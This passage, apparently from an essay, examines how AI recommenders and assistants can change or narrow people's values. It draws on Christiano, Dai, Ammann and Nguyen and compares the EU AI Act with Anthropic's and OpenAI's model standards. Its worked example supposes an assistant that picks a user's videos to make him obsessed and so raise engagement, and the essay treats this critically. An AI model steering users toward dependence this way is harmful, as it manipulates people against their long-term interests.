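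Engineered preference change might also deserve a stricter standard because it is new. In an online exchange in 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano sketched how someone might argue that changes in human values are a serious danger. One such argument was that human values are "hardened" against the kinds of change that occur naturally, but less robust against new kinds. For instance, people have long experience of flatterers and salesmen, and parents warn their children about them, but there are no traditional sayings about online feeds.

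Christiano offered another reason to treat ordinary change differently. People alive today got their values from past changes, so perhaps they should accept that ordinary change will continue. But they needn't be as tolerant of a new kind of change that has never benefited them.

If the idea about hardening is right, it supports extra caution about anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is a machine. Television, for example, was unfamiliar to the schoolgirls of Nadroga in 1995. The idea also suggests that people might need less protection from feeds after a generation or two, unless feeds change faster than people learn to resist them. But Christiano offered the idea as a possible step in an argument, without evidence, and it is hard to test because people who seem well defended against salesmen may not have met a skilled one.

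Christiano was replying to Wei Dai, another writer on AI, who worried that AI systems with good motives could still corrupt people's values. Dai considered this risk comparable to the risk from AI systems with bad motives, and put both above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived fairly soon. Christiano thought work on corrupted values would do roughly a tenth as much good as work on AI systems' motives. He later explained that he was estimating how much the work would achieve, not how much was at stake.

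Christiano had two main reasons. He thought the argument for a large danger depended on many steps all being true. (If an argument has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of being true, there is about a 3 percent chance that all of them are.) He also thought that people who cared about the problem already had a fair idea of how to avoid it, once AI systems reliably tried to do what people wanted. They could keep their reflection about values separate from the competition and consumption that might distort it. In the extreme case, a person would think and mature in isolation, at her own pace, and take control of her resources only when she was ready. For everyone else, Christiano thought the main obstacle was that most people don't care how their values change, and that research does little to fix this.

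Dai drew the opposite lesson from that indifference, arguing that if people don't protect their values, the designers of AI systems have more influence over them, so it matters more that the designers know what they are doing. Dai also thought it would be easier to convince a fairly small number of designers than all of their users. This seems right about Finley, who never thought about the feed's effects and depended almost entirely on its designers for protection.

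Dai and Christiano disagreed less about what to do than their estimates suggest. Dai counted about twenty people working full-time on AI systems' motives and none on corrupted values, and argued that even by Christiano's figures, at least two people should be working on corrupted values. Christiano was happy with about ten people working on motives for every one working on corrupted values.

Christiano and Dai disagreed more deeply about what it means for values to go wrong. Christiano had described the problem as one of people's preferences about how their values evolve. Dai compared this with saying that mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs evolve, when what they want is true beliefs. If there are truths about values, people could get the change they asked for and still be mistaken. Suppose a user asks an AI system to help her work out what she really values by a certain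 method. Dai thought that if such truths exist, the system might have to warn her that the method would mislead her. Christiano replied that people can be wrong about what they want even if there are no moral truths, so a helpful system would have reason to warn her either way.

Dai's point matters more for values than for tastes. Someone who learns from an app to enjoy cruelty may be mistaken about cruelty, but it is much less clear what a new jazz lover could be mistaken about. That is a reason to be stricter about influence on values than on musical taste.

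Isolation protects people from bad influences, but it also keeps out good ones. For example, a woman who developed her tastes alone in a room would not be corrupted by a recommendation feed, but she would also never hear gamelan music.

### A duty not to obstruct

Ammann argues that it can be wrong for machines to prevent legitimate changes in people's values, as well as to cause illegitimate ones. People usually expect their beliefs to fit the world and try to make the world fit their values. But someone who never lets the world change her values cannot improve them. Ammann's example is a society that systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from pursuits that might change what they value. We would call it authoritarian, because it exercises arbitrary power over people and stops them from shaping their own lives.

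She supports this with three ideas from moral philosophy. The first, following Kant, is that if I want to protect my own ability to develop my values, I should want to protect yours. The second, following John Rawls, is that people designing a society without knowing their place in it would want everyone to have this freedom. The third, following John Stuart Mill, is that people have so often been wrong about what is right or valuable that they should leave themselves room to change their minds.

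Her example of a machine that obstructs is an AI assistant that helps George find a hobby. If it optimises for a fixed estimate of his existing values, or for making him more predictable, he is less likely to come across anything really new to him. Reward lock-in, in which a system holds people to their original preferences, could have the same result.

These arguments support letting George look for a new hobby more clearly than they support surprising him with one. Behind Rawls's veil, people would surely want to be free to try jazz, but it is less obvious that they would want an app to interrupt their films with it. A librarian who hides the jazz records obstructs people in a way that a library without any does not, and it can be hard to tell which of the two a recommender more closely resembles. Narrow suggestions do George little wrong if he can easily search for anything he likes, but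 if he hears about nearly everything through the assistant, leaving something out has almost the same effect as hiding it.

A stricter standard for machines can make this problem worse. If a company faces penalties only for changing tastes, its safest course is to keep giving people what they already like, and Mina would never hear gamelan. Letting users choose how much unfamiliar material they get, and change that choice later, could reduce the conflict, though not for users who never open the settings. Mina would then be in something like Daniel's position, looking for something new without knowing whether she would like it.

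Ammann thinks the exploitation of people's changeable values is the more pressing danger at present. But she also wants to know whether machines could make people better at developing their own values, which neither banning influence nor giving people what they want would achieve.

### When a number takes over

A person's values can also narrow without a manipulator. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one way this happens value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason from that version instead. For example, a woman buys a step counter because she enjoys walking and wants to be healthy. A year later she walks round her kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000 steps, and skips swimming because the counter doesn't record it.

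Ammann uses Nguyen's related account of "value collapse" to explain why such a change can last. People pay attention to what they value, and a precise measure narrows that attention. Students who care about their grade average notice what raises it, and may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, which the average doesn't capture. They then have fewer chances to discover that the measure leaves something out. Universities could hardly compare history students with mathematics students without numbers, but numbers make the comparison possible only by omitting most of the detail.

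Value capture doesn't fit well with rules about manipulation. The step counter shows its number openly, and its maker may have wanted only to help people exercise. The woman can take it off whenever she likes, so the case also seems to meet Ammann's requirement that she be able to change course. But she has less reason to do so, because she now judges her walks by the number. Weimer's condition, that a person be able to recognise when new evidence calls for reconsidering, comes closer to describing the problem.

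Universities cause value capture with grades as readily as companies do with apps, which supports a single standard. AI could make value capture more common, though. Ammann imagines a firm that uses AI to sort job applications by its existing criteria. A human reader might come across an unusual applicant and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong thing. The AI system would be better at finding people who fit the criteria and at ignoring everyone else, so the firm would have fewer chances to discover such mistakes. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly warns that a system can become very good at satisfying consumer wants that it helped to create, intensify or narrow.

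### A foreign culture through a feed

Many people now meet a foreign culture through a recommender. Imagine a teenager in Lisbon whose feed shows her a Korean drama. She watches forty more over the next year, starts learning Korean, and wants to eat what the characters eat. The writers and actors weren't thinking of her, so the dramas are much like the imported television that reached Fiji. But the feed selected which ones she saw based on how she responded, and a programme buyer for a Fijian broadcaster couldn't do that.

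The feed's selection affects what she learns about Korea as well as how much she watches. It shows her whatever holds her attention, so she sees many rooftop confessions and very little of the dull daily life she would also experience if she moved to Seoul. She may therefore have come to love a version of Korea made up of its most gripping scenes.

She could find out by spending time with parts of the culture that no system picked for her, such as films a Korean friend likes. If she still enjoys them, the feed mainly introduced her to something that suits her. If she doesn't, she may just love Korean dramas, which is a fine taste, but she would have been wrong to think it extended to Korean culture more broadly.

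It would be a mistake to condemn her new taste because it came through a feed, or to excuse the feed because it showed her real culture. A feed that kept her on Portuguese programmes would have left her tastes alone but deprived her of all this. Evidence that the feed selected dramas to make her need more of them, or made it hard for her to find anything else, would count against it.

### What current rules require

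Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

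The ban most resembles Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's test of hidden influence, but it also requires harm. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission distinguished manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects a person's autonomy. It also considered a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and concluded that the discomfort of quitting would not amount to significant harm. The ban therefore tests more than legitimacy, since the same technique can be lawful or unlawful depending on what it leads people to do.

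The Act applies only to AI systems, but it doesn't clearly hold machines to a stricter standard. Its wording about informed decisions closely follows a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which covers traders whether or not they use software.

Anthropic published its standard for its own models in January 2026, in a document it calls a constitution (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone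 people return to because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to.

Anthropic's standard resembles Christman's test, because it depends on what a person would think if she considered the matter properly, and it has some of the same difficulties. Claude has to guess what she would endorse, and Anthropic's wording leaves open whether the earlier or the later self does the endorsing, which matters if relying on Claude has changed her. Anthropic also sets conditions besides endorsement. It counts flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism as disrespectful. It lists support for a person's growth among the signs of real care, which leaves room for Claude to help people change.

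OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as the instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the revised Model Spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), committed the company to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also described a balance that included not steering users with an agenda.

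*ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) describes an example from the new document in which a user compares job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. Users can also ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This guidance comes closest to Ammann's criterion, because it emphasises a person's ability to direct what happens and change course. It protects the user best when she notices that something needs correcting. If she wanted predictable hours when her children were small and hasn't thought about it since, she may accept the assumption without asking whether it is still true.

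Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their documents for their own models, not for video platforms, so to compare all three rules we suppose that an assistant built on one of those models chose Finley's videos. The table shows how each rule would probably apply.

| Rule | The assistant follows Finley's clicks | It selects for obsession, and Finley is happy | It selects for obsession, and Finley loses the rent money |
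|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act | Allowed | Allowed, because there is no significant harm | Banned if the technique was manipulative and impaired Finley's decisions |
| Anthropic's constitution | Depends on what Finley would endorse | Fails | Fails |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Passes if Finley can see and correct the assumptions | Fails | Fails |

Whether the assistant violated the Act depends heavily on how Finley's obsession turns out. Even if Finley lost the rent money, a regulator would have to show that the assistant did more than recommend music that Finley enjoyed. Finley knew that software was choosing the videos, and spending too much on concerts doesn't prove that the software impaired any decision.

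Selecting for obsession would violate both companies' standards even if Finley ends up happy. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to maximise engagement at the expense of people's long-term interests, and an assistant that chose jazz because obsessives watch more would be pursuing engagement whether or not Finley benefited. Under OpenAI's standard, it would be failing to help Finley choose freely, and hiding the reason would make this worse. Under both standards, it would be less serious if the assistant only followed clicks. It could tell Finley that it was suggesting jazz because Finley had finished two jazz videos, and ask whether Finley wanted something else.

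The companies' standards are more demanding than the Act but have less force. Lawfare described Anthropic's constitution as a company's attempt to govern its technology from within. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape", but it still writes the Spec and sets the limits itself. That falls short of the negotiation among everyone affected that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for. When OpenAI revised the Spec, it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the document, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

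*SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure such gaps in 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent against Anthropic's constitution of the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent against OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including one about avoiding political manipulation. These models and documents are now out of date. The main comparison also used the same model to answer and to judge, so a model that misinterpreted a rule when answering could repeat the mistake when judging.

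Rules for cases like Finley's are also hard to write. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version much like the old one, which he considered solid. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An assistant clearly shouldn't secretly make Finley obsessed for profit, but it is harder to say what it should do if it honestly expects that Finley would love jazz and then give up the choir.

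None of the three rules deals fully with obstruction. Suppose the assistant remembers that Finley loves jazz and suggests little else for the next ten years. The Act doesn't prohibit this, since nobody has deceived Finley or done significant harm. Anthropic's support for growth gives Claude a reason to suggest something new, but Finley might well endorse ten years of jazz on reflection, having heard little else. OpenAI's standard would let Finley correct the assistant at any time, but Finley might never think to ask for something else.
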